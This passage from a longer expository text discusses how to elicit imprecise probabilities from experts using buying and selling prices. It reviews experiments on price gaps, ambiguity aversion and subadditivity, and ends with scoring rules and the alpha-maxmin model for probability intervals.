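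Eighty people gave 194 assessments, covering 32 of the 64 matches. In just over 20% of the assessments, the participant's clicks settled every dot on the screen, which amounts to giving a single probability for each outcome. In the rest, anything from a few dots to nearly all of them remained undecided. Quaeghebeur and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't allow for imprecision may commit people to gambles they don't want.

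The design may have made imprecision look more common than it was, because the program treated every unmarked dot as undecided. Someone with exact opinions who stopped after two clicks would have looked very unsure, and 153 of the 194 assessments contained three clicks or fewer. The most popular gamble risked 1 to win 4 on a single outcome. Accepting it shows only that the person would pay at least 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if that outcome occurs.

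The complaints about the website make this explanation more plausible. Hardly anyone used the feedback form, but participants the researchers knew, including some with experience of modelling uncertainty, found the interface too complex. The algorithm also found bets for only 20 of the 32 matches. On average, it left out a third of the people who had assessed a match, usually those whose assessments committed them to the least. These people got no payoff from which to learn how good their assessments were. The experiment showed that people can use such an interface, but when surveying busy experts, it would be better to ask for two prices on a few well-chosen tickets.

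### A journal that publishes prices

The economist Edward Leamer wanted scientists to publish binding prices alongside their findings. In his example, an economist has studied the data and judged how likely the Treasury bill rate is to rise in a year when money growth speeds up. Readers would like to know that probability, but the economist has no incentive to reveal it. In *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, Leamer (1986) considers three ways of making authors bet on their conclusions.

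He rejects de Finetti's single price because it is unfair to the person who sets it. Readers could choose whether to buy or sell at that price, so authors would be reluctant to play. He also rejects the random-price mechanism, which he calls Marschak's game, because the journal would have to fund it and poorly informed authors would have no reason to stay away. Under that mechanism, an author who honestly names a price p expects to gain p²/2 per ticket, even if little work went into choosing p.

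Leamer therefore proposes that authors publish a buying price and a selling price. An author could propose a ticket on a new question, and the editors would decide whether it would interest enough readers. For an existing ticket, the journal would automatically publish any higher buying price or lower selling price. It could also print an article on the method behind the prices if the analysis was interesting enough. Subscribers could trade with authors at the published prices. The journal would hold the stakes until the question was settled, and would report all contracts and payments. Authors could withdraw their prices at any time, and the previous best price would then apply.

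The journal's spread could be narrower than any single author's. If one author would buy at 0.10 and sell at 0.40, and another would buy at 0.25 and sell at 0.60, the journal would show a buying price of 0.25 and a selling price of 0.40. Leamer hoped readers could see a field make progress as its published intervals narrowed and moved towards 0 or 1. Editors could then reward empirical work according to how far it moved the prices.

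Leamer calls the scheme "half-baked" and concedes that strategic considerations would affect the prices. For example, an author who believes that an event has a 20% chance gains nothing on average by buying a ticket at 0.20, so she would offer less and raise her offer only to beat a rival. Leamer also accepts that rich authors might set the prices instead of informed ones, though he expects money to pass in the long run from those who are wrong to those who are right. For journals worried about unequal wealth or laws against lotteries, he suggests an invented currency called "smarts". Each subscriber would start with a thousand, and the one with the most at the end of the year might win a free subscription. He adds that statisticians might want to test whether the winners were skilled or just lucky.

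Leamer ended by naming his own prices for a ticket on the claim that a journal listed in the 1980 Social Science Citation Index would adopt the scheme by 1990. He would buy at 0.00001 and sell at 0.02. These prices correspond to odds of 99,999 to 1 and 49 to 1 against, even though they differ by just under 0.02. For rare events, the two prices can be close together even when there is a great deal of disagreement or doubt, so their ratio is more informative than their difference.

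### What a spread measures

Many theorists take a wide spread as a sign that the expert has little evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about 50 of 100 tosses might buy and sell a ticket on heads at 0.5. If she knew nothing about the coin, she might buy only near 0 and sell only near 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that Walley tentatively suggested using the spread to measure the weight of evidence, and explains why this doesn't always work.

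An expert with plenty of evidence may still name a wide spread if the evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails. Learning something can also widen a spread, an effect called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White imagines a statement about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether it is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, you would buy and sell a ticket on heads at 0.5. Suppose the coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads only if the statement is true, and you have no idea whether it is, so your buying price falls to 0 and your selling price rises to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing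 up.

Prices of exactly 0 and 1 can also leave an expert unable to learn from new evidence. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Under the usual rule for updating, an expert whose prices were 0.01 and 0.99 moves to about 0.50 and 0.9999. But an expert who started at 0 and 1 stays there, because no evidence of this kind can move a probability away from either extreme. Walley accepted this as a consequence of modelling complete ignorance, and noted that prices close to 0 and 1 avoid the problem.

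Traders explain spreads differently, by *adverse selection*, the risk that people will trade with them mainly when those people know more than they do. *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who is risk-neutral, has no trading costs and expects no profit on any trade, but still sets a spread because some customers are better informed.

Suppose the dealer thinks an event has a 50% chance. Of every 100 customers, 20 know whether it will happen, and the other 80 buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 60 customers want to buy a ticket, and if it isn't, 40 do. A request to buy therefore raises the dealer's probability to 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6, and she must charge 0.6 to break even on a ticket that pays 1. By the same reasoning, she will pay only 0.4 to someone who wants to sell. At every point she has a single probability,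 and her spread of 0.2 comes entirely from the customers who know more.

In the guest post *Making Markets*, Kythe, a programmer who works in finance, describes using a buying price and a selling price in conversation. Someone who says "40 at 60" will buy a $100 ticket for $40 and sell one for $60. Kythe would set both prices close to 50 for whether the 12,345th digit of pi is even, but would widen the gap if the other person could look it up. If an Estonian asked whether the name of Estonia's head of state has an even number of letters, Kythe would say "0 at 100", even though Kythe's own knowledge is the same whoever is asking. Kythe also widens the gap to allow for the chance that the other person won't pay, and for money tied up in bets that take years to settle.

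Caution of this kind may also explain why people refuse to give a probability. Kuhn, in *Probability, uncertainty, and markets*, distinguishes a person's internal probability from one she would act on. The person asking has often thought more about the question, so naming the same price for buying and selling means taking a risk for no reward. Kuhn adds that a person may also refuse because she expects her opinion to change with more thought. A commenter on the post says he would gladly report a probability that aliens exist, but would change it if someone wanted to bet against it.

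Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that someone with an ordinary single probability may still quote a spread because the other party may have hidden information. He grants that one can imagine settings with no strategic considerations where people would still be averse to uncertainty, but he doubts that they matter much in economic life. They do matter to an interviewer, who can create something close to one by drawing the prices at random and asking a question that nobody in the room can answer. The expert then has no better-informed opponent to fear, so any remaining spread can't be a rational defence against one, although it might still be a habit learned from ordinary bargaining. If the expert thinks that the interviewer chose the question or the price because she knows something, the expert's spread reflects both doubts about the event and suspicion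 of the interviewer.

### Deciding with two prices

Bayesians, who represent belief with a single probability, object that people have to act even when they are unsure. Wheeler gives an example in which two prices alone don't settle what to do. Suppose someone would buy a ticket on an event at 0.30 and sell it at 0.70. She can choose that ticket, a ticket on the opposite event, or 0.40 for certain. Under one rule, she chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. Each ticket might be worth as little as 0.30 to her, so she takes the 0.40. Under another rule, she can choose only an option that is best for at least one probability in her interval. Whatever the probability, one of the tickets is worth at least 0.50, so she can't choose the 0.40. With a single probability, she would take the ticket worth more.

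The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related problem about decisions made one after another. Someone is offered two bets on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. If her buying and selling prices for heads are 0 and 1, she has no clear reason to accept either bet, so she might refuse both, although together they would have paid her 5 whatever happened. Elga concluded that beliefs should be single probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule for two-price decisions that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that rules permitting her to refuse both are also legitimate, and that the stricter rule leads to odd choices in other cases. Having two prices therefore doesn't force her to refuse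 both bets, but she also needs a decision rule, and theorists disagree about which one.

Another objection is that separate buying and selling prices may reveal little about a person's beliefs. Jon Williamson points out that she might refuse every bet except on extremely favourable terms, whereas a single price at which she must buy or sell does show something about what she believes. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an earlier remark by the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who wrote in 1983 that a number someone names only because she has to may be falsely precise. Both concerns are valid, since an evasive expert can avoid answering if there is no penalty for a wide spread, and a careful expert has to invent an answer if only a single price is allowed.

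An expert who advises someone else doesn't need to settle the decision herself. Suppose the engineer's prices of 0.10 and 0.30 mean that she puts the chance of a late opening between 70% and 90%. A delay would cost the city €1 million, and renting a ferry would prevent the whole loss. If the ferry costs €200,000, renting it makes sense at any probability above 20%, so the city can rent it without a more exact figure. If it costs €800,000, the threshold is 80%, which falls inside her interval. The city then knows that her estimate doesn't settle the choice, and it can pay for another inspection or decide on other grounds.

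If the city can't wait for an inspection, it may still want one number. Smith saw no conflict between giving an interval and using a single number, since in his theory the probabilities lie inside the intervals and people choose actions by expected utility. The encyclopedia describes a 2017 proposal by Lyon to record a "best guess" along with the interval, which makes it easier to combine the answers of several experts. The engineer could give her two prices and add 20% as her best guess.

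## How people set the two prices

If the city takes the engineer's prices of 0.10 and 0.30 as the lowest and highest probabilities she thinks possible, it assumes she set them the way Walley's theory describes. Experiments give several reasons to doubt this. People name different buying and selling prices even for lotteries whose chances they know exactly. When they don't know the chances, they may lower both prices instead of moving them apart.

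### Unknown chances and owned tickets

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices, because the choice for red implies a probability below 50% and the choice for black implies one above 50%.

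*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, as with the second urn. *Ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of betting under such uncertainty, produces a spread. Someone might pay 0.50 for a ticket on either colour from the first urn but only 0.40 for a ticket on either colour from the second. Her two prices for the second urn add up to 0.80, so the implied spread is 0.20. A fully cautious person who, like her, knew nothing about the second urn would pay 0 for either ticket. Her spread therefore depends on both how much information is missing and how much she dislikes missing it.

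A spread can also appear when no information is missing. People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which the economist Richard Thaler named the *endowment effect* in 1980. He explained it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A seller sees giving up the ticket as a loss, while a buyer sees getting it as a gain.

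*Buying and Selling Risk* (Güth, Ploner and Soraperra, 2014) measured the effect with 254 students in Jena, Germany. Every student named a buying price and a selling price for each of 13 lotteries with stated chances. Half the students faced random prices, as in the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak mechanism, and the average gap between their two prices was €2.23. The other half traded with each other under rules that also rewarded honesty, and their average gap was €2.06. The high and low prizes differed by about €13.50 on average, so these gaps equal roughly 0.16 on a ticket that pays 1.

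Some researchers have blamed such gaps on confusing instructions. As Güth and colleagues recount, Plott and Zeiler (2005) found no significant gap for coffee mugs after making sure that participants understood the task. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) then showed that the gap for lotteries persists under the same strict procedures, which matters here because a ticket is a lottery.

### Eleven card games

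Smithson and Campbell (2009), in *Buying and Selling Prices under Risk, Ambiguity and Conflict*, tested whether the gap between people's buying and selling prices is wider when the chances are unknown than when they are known. They asked 88 people to price 11 card games in an online survey. Most were friends and colleagues of Campbell, and they had little background in mathematics. In each game, a player would draw one card from a deck of 100 and win $10 if it was a winning card. Nobody played the games. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups, and asked one group for the most they would pay to play and the other for the lowest price at which they would sell a free ticket.

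| Type of game | What participants knew about the number of winning cards | Mean price |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | Exactly 25, 40, 50, 60 or 75 | $4.32 |
| Ambiguous | Between 30 and 70, between 15 and 85, or between 0 and 100 | $3.17 |
| Conflicting | Two earlier players claimed 40 and 60, 30 and 70, or 20 and 80, and one was about right | $3.57 |

Each type of game has an expected win of $5 at the midpoint or average chance. The researchers also matched the variances of the unknown probabilities. If every probability in a range of width w is equally likely, the variance is w²/12. If two claims that differ by d are equally likely to be right, the variance is d²/4. The range from 0 to 100 cards (w = 1) has a variance of 0.083, and the claims of 20 and 80 (d = 0.6) have a variance of 0.09.

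Participants paid or asked less for the ambiguous and conflicting games than for those with known chances. Prices for the ambiguous and conflicting games did not differ significantly, but participants discounted the ambiguous games more relative to their own prices for games with known chances. This was surprising because people in earlier experiments had preferred vague sources that agreed over precise sources that disagreed. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon and colleagues (2012) also concluded that people can treat the same set of probabilities differently in different contexts.

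Smithson and Campbell studied the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices with a model in which a person's price is the average chance of winning multiplied by a dollar value for the prize. For known chances, that value was $9.30 in one group and $0.77 lower in the other. Ambiguity widened this difference by another $0.78 and conflict by $0.52, although the uncertainty range for conflict included zero. At an average chance of 50%, the price gap is therefore about $0.39 for known chances, $0.78 for ambiguous games and $0.65 for conflicting ones.

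The paper is unclear about which group named the higher prices. According to the text, sellers asked more than buyers offered, as the endowment effect predicts. But by the paper's definitions, the −0.77 in its table of results applies to the sellers, which would mean that they asked less. In a separate analysis, buyers marked down the uncertain games more than sellers did. This agrees with the text, so the paper most likely swaps the codes for the two groups when it describes the model. The size of the gap is the same either way.

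Smithson and Campbell did not find that the gap between buying and selling prices grew with the range of possible winning cards, as it should if people set their prices at the limits of what is possible. A fully cautious person would buy a game with 30 to 70 winning cards at $3 and sell it at $7, but would buy a game with 0 to 100 winning cards at $0 and sell it at $10. Letting the gap depend on the variance of the probabilities did not significantly improve the researchers' model. A fully cautious seller should also ask more for an ambiguous game than for one with a known 50% chance, but in the model both buyers' and sellers' prices were lower for the ambiguous game. Smithson and Campbell suggest that people treat missing information as a defect in the game, however much is missing.

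Ambiguity can raise selling prices as well as lower them. *Preference Reversals Under Ambiguity* (Maafi, 2010) found that it raised prices for bets with a small chance of a large prize and lowered them for bets with a large chance of a small prize. Smithson and Campbell's ambiguous games all centred on a probability of 50%, so they provide no evidence about rare events.

They also can't show any individual's spread, because nobody named both prices. A gap of $0.78 between the groups could arise if everyone had a modest spread, or if a few people had enormous ones. Guessing a person's selling price from her buying price is risky too. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) argues that the two prices are less closely related than people tend to assume.

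By contrast, Eisenberger and Weber's earlier experiment, reported in *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Risky and Ambiguous Lotteries* (1995), used the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak mechanism and found that the average ratio of selling to buying prices was very similar for known and unknown chances. In Smithson and Campbell's model, which assumes that sellers did ask more, the ratio rises from about 1.09 for known chances to 1.25 for unknown ones. The hypothetical payments in the card games may explain the difference, but we can't tell from two experiments with different designs.

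Eisenberger and Weber also asked for *short-selling* prices, the prices people want for selling a lottery they don't own, where they must pay any prize themselves. These are closer to the selling price in Walley's theory. Sellers in the experiments by Güth and colleagues and by Smithson and Campbell gave up a ticket they had been given, so they risked missing out on a prize but never had to pay one. An interviewer who wants an upper probability should make clear that the expert is taking on a duty to pay, and shouldn't assume that the price gaps from experiments with free tickets carry over exactly.

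### Practice narrows the average gap

People may ask high and offer low because that is how they bargain in everyday life. If so, the gap should narrow as they practice with a mechanism that gives them no reason to do this. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tested this with 175 students at the University of East Anglia. The students bought and sold two lotteries, one with a 19% chance of £18 and the other with an 81% chance of £4. They traded in groups of five or seven at the group's median price. Each auction ran six times in a row, and after every round the students learned the price and whether they had traded.

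| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **19% chance of £18** | | |
| Mean selling price | £5.39 | £4.14 |
| Mean buying price | £3.93 | £3.61 |
| Mean gap | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Students whose buying price exceeded their selling price | 34 | 66 |
| **81% chance of £4** | | |
| Mean selling price | £3.49 | £3.15 |
| Mean buying price | £2.90 | £2.75 |
| Mean gap | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Students whose buying price exceeded their selling price | 46 | 52 |

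The gap between the median buying and selling prices shrank mainly because sellers asked for less, and by the sixth round it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers explain how trading in a market might lead people to change their prices. A buyer who wins the lottery at a price above what it is worth to her has a reason to bid less next time. If her mistake doesn't change whether she trades, she loses no money and has no reason to correct it. The mechanism therefore gives people a reason to correct their bids when those bids are near the market price.

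Most individuals still didn't have a single price. For the £18 lottery, only 20 students named equal buying and selling prices in the first round, and only 20 did in the sixth. The differences between students' two prices were almost as scattered as before, but they now centred closer to zero. Practice therefore made negative spreads, which an opponent can exploit, almost twice as common for this lottery, even though someone who saw only the averages could conclude that it makes people consistent.

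Loomes and colleagues infer that the students' valuations were imprecise. A person may see a range of prices as reasonable and have no firm reason to choose one. *Decision Making and Trade without Probabilities* (Stecher, Lunawat and colleagues, 2007) makes a similar assumption in a model of investors who know only the lowest and highest possible return. A seller with no probabilities for the returns in between can reasonably set her price anywhere in the range. If someone picks both her buying and selling prices this way, independently and from the same range, her buying price will be higher about half the time.

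### Reporting a range of matching probabilities

Matching probabilities involve no selling and no money prices, so neither ownership nor bargaining should affect them. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 students at the University of Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, in each of 12 rounds, with a chance to win 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, a student gave either a single matching probability or a range. The researchers then drew a known chance of winning at random. The student received the known chance if it was above her range, the bet on the shape if it was below, and one or the other with equal probability if it fell inside. In a third question, she could bet on either shape or have a random draw choose between them.

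In 59% of rounds, students gave a single number for each shape, and most of these answers were consistent with an ordinary probability. Students were usually either certain which shape was larger or gave 0.5 to both. In the other 41% of rounds, they gave at least one range, and in 91% of those rounds they also let the random draw decide between the shapes.

The usual kind of ambiguity aversion can't explain the ranges. An ambiguity-averse person might lower her matching probability for each bet to 0.40, but each would still be a single number. Students gave pairs of single numbers that fitted this pattern in only 0.5% of rounds. When they gave ranges, the upper limits for the two shapes added up to 1.26 on average, although common models of ambiguity aversion require a sum of at most 1.

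Someone who can't narrow down the chance could easily give upper limits that add up to 1.26. If she thinks the left shape has between a 37% and a 63% chance of being larger, she must think the same of the right one. Her lower limits then add up to 0.74, and the average of all four limits is 0.5. In about half of the rounds with ranges, this average was between 0.49 and 0.51. Halevy and colleagues conclude that many students chose at random because they could not rank the two bets, but caution that they didn't design the experiment to test this explanation.

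A range of this kind doesn't reflect ignorance alone. The researchers showed each student a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares. Students bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for squares and 55% for rectangles. But they gave a range in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% with rectangles. Comparing rectangles requires combining two side lengths, rather than judging just one as with squares. The students seem to have given ranges more often when the judgment was awkward to make, even though they were about as accurate.

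### When buying prices add up to more than 1

People's dislike of unknown chances lowers their buying prices, but feeling knowledgeable about the subject can raise them. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event they think equally likely, and will pay a significant premium to do so. They don't have this preference on other subjects. In *Ability, Chance, and Ambiguity Aversion*, Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) reported three experiments in which ambiguity aversion and feeling competent affected choices independently.

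Suppose the engineer gives her bridge a 20% chance of opening on time. Because she enjoys backing her own judgment, she would pay 0.23 for the ticket on E and 0.84 for the ticket on not-E. Her buying prices add up to 1.07, although there is nothing wrong with her probability. The extra she pays can also hide a real spread. If her uncertainty would have made her buying prices add up to 0.90 and she adds 0.05 to each, they add up to 1, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that she had a precise probability. Heath and Tversky themselves question whether one can infer beliefs from preferences between bets.

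The way an interviewer presents a bet matters too. Fox and Tversky (1995) found in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* that people showed ambiguity aversion when they evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but that the aversion seemed to disappear when they saw only one of them. The matching method always sets an uncertain event beside a bag with known contents, so it may provoke some of the aversion the analyst wants to avoid.

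Sums above 1 may also come from the judgments of probability themselves. In *support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgments. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

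where s is the support for each description. If an interviewer asks about A and B and describes both in the same way each time, the two judgments add up to 1. But breaking a description into parts tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

The analyst who priced slow, moderate and rapid falls in battery prices might give each outcome a support of 4 when she thinks about it by name, but give the other two a combined support of only 5, instead of 8, when she lumps them together as "anything else". She would then judge each outcome to have a probability of 4/(4 + 5), or about 0.44. If she set her buying prices accordingly, they would add up to 1.33, and an opponent could sell her all three tickets at a guaranteed profit. This pattern, in which the parts add up to more than the whole, is called *subadditivity*.

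An interviewer can create the same problem with only two tickets by changing the wording. Suppose "opens on time" has a support of 2 and "opens late" has a support of 8, so the engineer gives opening on time a probability of 0.20. If the interviewer then asks about "opens late because of strikes, bad weather, faulty steel or anything else", the support for lateness might rise to 12. The engineer would then give lateness a probability of 12/14, or about 0.86, and her two answers would add up to 1.06. The interviewer should therefore describe the event and its opposite in the same words both times. Tversky and Koehler also found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 similar bridges would open on time.

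### What a spread of 0.30 may contain

The gaps from these experiments are easier to compare as shares of the prize, as if each ticket paid 1.

| Experiment | Lottery | Gap on a ticket paying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Güth and colleagues | Known chances from 12.5% to 87.5% | about 0.16 |
| Loomes and colleagues | 19% chance of £18 | 0.08 in round 1, 0.03 in round 6 |
| Loomes and colleagues | 81% chance of £4 | 0.15 in round 1, 0.10 in round 6 |
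| Smithson and Campbell | Known 50% chance | 0.04 |
| Smithson and Campbell | Ambiguous, centred on 50% | 0.08 |

Ordinary trading habits can therefore produce a spread of 0.10 or more when nobody is ignorant of anything. Suppose two engineers both buy a ticket on the bridge at 0.10 and sell it at 0.40. Their spreads of 0.30 might have come about in different ways:

| Cause | First engineer | Second engineer |
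|---|---|---|
| A range of probabilities she can't narrow down | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Asking more as a seller, whatever the chances | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Marking down any bet with unknown chances | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Fear that the other party knows more | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first engineer has little idea whether the bridge will open on time, while the second has a fairly exact opinion but dislikes trading. To tell them apart, the interviewer can ask each to price a ticket on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. Both engineers know the probability of drawing red, so the first's spread should be about 0.06 and the second's about 0.14. Subtracting these from their spreads of 0.30 on the bridge leaves 0.24 and 0.16 unexplained. If the interviewer draws the trading price at random and tells them so beforehand, they should be less afraid of a better-informed opponent,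 and the unexplained amounts should fall to about 0.22 and 0.12.

These subtractions assume that the causes add up, which no experiment described here has shown. Each price also contains some random error, so the interviewer should repeat a few questions to see how much the answers vary. But including a known bag adds little work, and without one the analyst can't tell how much of the expert's spread would appear with any ticket.

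### Turning inconsistent prices into an answer

Suppose the first engineer answers in the other form and names buying prices of 0.10 for E and 0.60 for not-E. These add up to 0.70, and the second implies a selling price for E of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The analyst could return the prices to her, rescale the two buying prices to add up to 1, take the midpoint of the buying and selling prices for E, or keep both.

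Rescaling divides each buying price by the sum of the two, which gives E a probability of 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. The midpoint of her buying and selling prices is 0.25. The results differ because the methods rely on different assumptions about how she lowered her prices. Rescaling recovers her probability p if she marked both tickets down by the same proportion, to kp and k(1 − p), while the midpoint recovers it if she marked both down by the same amount, to p − d and 1 − p − d.

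For rare events, the choice between rescaling and taking the midpoint can affect the probability more than the expert's own prices do. If she would pay 0.001 for E and 0.90 for not-E, rescaling gives about 0.0011 and the midpoint gives 0.0505, which is about 45 times as high. The midpoint is higher because it adds half of her spread to her price for E, however unlikely she thinks E is.

The experiments don't show that either method is right. In Halevy and colleagues' data, the midpoints of the ranges for the two shapes often added up to about 1, which at least makes the midpoint consistent. But Güth and colleagues estimated that buyers gave too little weight to the chance of winning. Their measure of pessimism is an exponent, with a median of about 1 for sellers and 2 for buyers. Doubling it squares the weight, so a weight of 0.45 becomes 0.20. If sellers' prices are closer to what people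 believe, the midpoint is too low.

In Loomes and colleagues' experiment, students priced a lottery that they knew had a 19% chance of paying £18. The midpoint of their average buying and selling prices in the first round was £4.66, which was too high because it implies a 26% chance. For the £4 lottery, the midpoint implied 80%, almost exactly the true 81%. One explanation is that people start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the chance of getting nothing, which inflates their prices for long shots. Even after six rounds, 42 of the 175 students asked more for the £18 lottery than for the £4 one but chose the £4 lottery when offered a choice between the two.

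If the interviewer returns the prices to the expert, she can say what went wrong. Loomes and colleagues review experiments showing that this kind of feedback can work. Chu and Chu (1990) put participants whose choices and prices were inconsistent through a cycle of trades that lost them money. The participants quickly learned to avoid such losses and carried the lesson over to new lotteries. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found similar effects when they only explained hypothetical losses, so an interviewer can give this feedback without taking the expert's money.

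Feedback could also teach an expert to hide her uncertainty. Suppose she would pay 0.10 for a bet on an event and 0.60 for a bet against it. If the interviewer treats these prices as a mistake, she can make them add up to 1 by inventing a number. They don't expose her to a sure loss, so the interviewer should only ask whether she would really refuse to trade the first bet between 0.10 and 0.40. If her buying prices were 0.30 and 0.80, she would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. The interviewer should show her this and let her decide which price to change. Rescaling the prices to 0.27 and 0.73 would remove the sure loss, but the interviewer wouldn't learn whether she misread a question, overlooked a possibility or likes to bet on her own judgment.

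When the engineer's two buying prices sum to less than 1, it is best to record both as she gave them, along with her prices for the known bag. An analyst who needs a single number can calculate it both ways and see whether the decision changes. With buying prices of 0.10 and 0.60, the chance that the bridge opens late is 75% by the midpoint and 86% by rescaling. Renting the €200,000 ferry is worthwhile at any chance above 20%, so the city should rent it in either case. The €800,000 ferry is worthwhile only above 80%, so the city should rent it according to rescaling but not according to the midpoint. Because the decision then depends on the choice of formula, the analyst should go back to the engineer.

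## Rewarding an honest interval

The engineer might say "between 10% and 30%" instead of naming prices. She could be describing what she knows, or making sure that nobody can call her wrong. The quadratic rule gives her a reason to be honest about a single number. A similar formula for ranges would use her two limits and the outcome to set her payment, and pay her most, on average, when both limits are honest.

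Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved that no scoring rule (a formula that sets the payment) for probability intervals is continuous, real-valued and strictly proper. A rule is continuous if a small change in the range causes only a small change in the payment, real-valued if the payment is an ordinary number, and strictly proper if the honest answer is the only best one. A flat fee is not strictly proper because it pays the same for every answer.

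### Two payments for two limits

Whatever range the engineer reports, a formula can attach only two payments to it, one for each outcome. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of €100, a report of 20% earns €36 if the bridge opens on time and €96 if it doesn't. Suppose we now want to add payments for the range 10–30%:

| If the bridge opens | If it doesn't | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| €34 | €94 | Someone who holds this range says "20%" and gets €2 more in either case |
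| €40 | €96 | Someone who is sure of 20% claims the range and expects €84.80 instead of €84 |
| €36 | €96 | The range pays the same as "20%", so nobody has a reason to prefer the true answer |

Any other pair of payments has one of the same defects. An expert with a range may be able to earn at least as much in both cases, and more in one, by stating some single number instead. An expert with an exact probability may gain by pretending to have a range. Or an expert who states the range may earn exactly what some single number would have earned. The first defect rewards false precision, since an expert who is unsure earns more by hiding it.

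The theorem also has consequences in philosophy. Jim Joyce had argued that beliefs are rational according to how close they are to the truth, and that a set of probabilities represents beliefs better than a single probability does. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

Trading with the expert at her own two prices doesn't solve the problem either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that her only safe prices against an opponent who knows the answer are 0 and 1.

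### The weight on the worst case

Matching probabilities involve no opponent, but they mix up what a person believes with how much she minds not knowing. Economists often separate the two with a model called *α-maxmin expected utility*. If a person's probability interval for an event runs from l to u, a ticket on the event is worth

αl + (1 − α)u

to her, where α is the weight she puts on the worst case. At α = 1 she considers only the lower limit. At α = ½ she treats the interval like its midpoint.

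Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, show why matching probabilities can't reveal the interval in this model. A bag contains 100 chips, some green and the rest yellow, and one of four earlier draws was green. Someone gives a matching probability of 0.66 for yellow on the next draw and 0.26 for green. At least two quite different intervals fit these answers:

| Weight on the worst case | Interval for yellow | Match for yellow | Match for green |
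|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.66 | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.66 | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.26 |

The two answers give two equations, but there are three unknowns: l, u and α. Adding the equations shows what the answers do reveal:

match for E + match for not-E = 1 − (2α − 1)(u − l).

The sum here is 0.92, which is 0.08 short of 1. This shortfall equals the width of the interval only if α is 1. In the table, the true widths are 0.40 and 0.10. Someone with α = ½ has no shortfall, however little she knows.

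Subtracting one equation from the other removes α and gives the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.70 in both rows. So if this model is right, an analyst who needs a single number from two matching probabilities should take the midpoint rather than rescale them. Rescaling would give 0.72.

Under this model, an expert who is cautious about an event and its opposite may still overpay for bets on a long list of unlikely events. Suppose an urn contains balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and a person considers any probability from 0 to 1 possible for each colour. With α = 0.8, she values a ticket on any one colour at 0.20, twice its value if she knew that the ten colours were equally common. If she bought all ten tickets at that price, she would spend 2 to collect 1. Yet she would pay only 0.40 in total for a ticket on red and a ticket on "not red", which also return 1 between them.

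### Urns with a guaranteed minimum

Abdellaoui and colleagues solve the problem by comparing the event with an urn whose contents are also partly unknown. The urn holds 100 balls, and the participant knows only the minimum numbers of red and blue balls. If at least 50 are red and at least 10 are blue, the other 40 could be either colour, so the chance of drawing red is between 0.50 and 0.90.

The researchers look for an urn that makes the participant indifferent twice, once between betting on the event and betting on red, and once between betting against the event and betting on blue. Write r for the lowest possible share of red balls in that urn and t for the highest. Her indifference means that

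αr + (1 − α)t = αl + (1 − α)u
α(1 − t) + (1 − α)(1 − r) = α(1 − u) + (1 − α)(1 − l).

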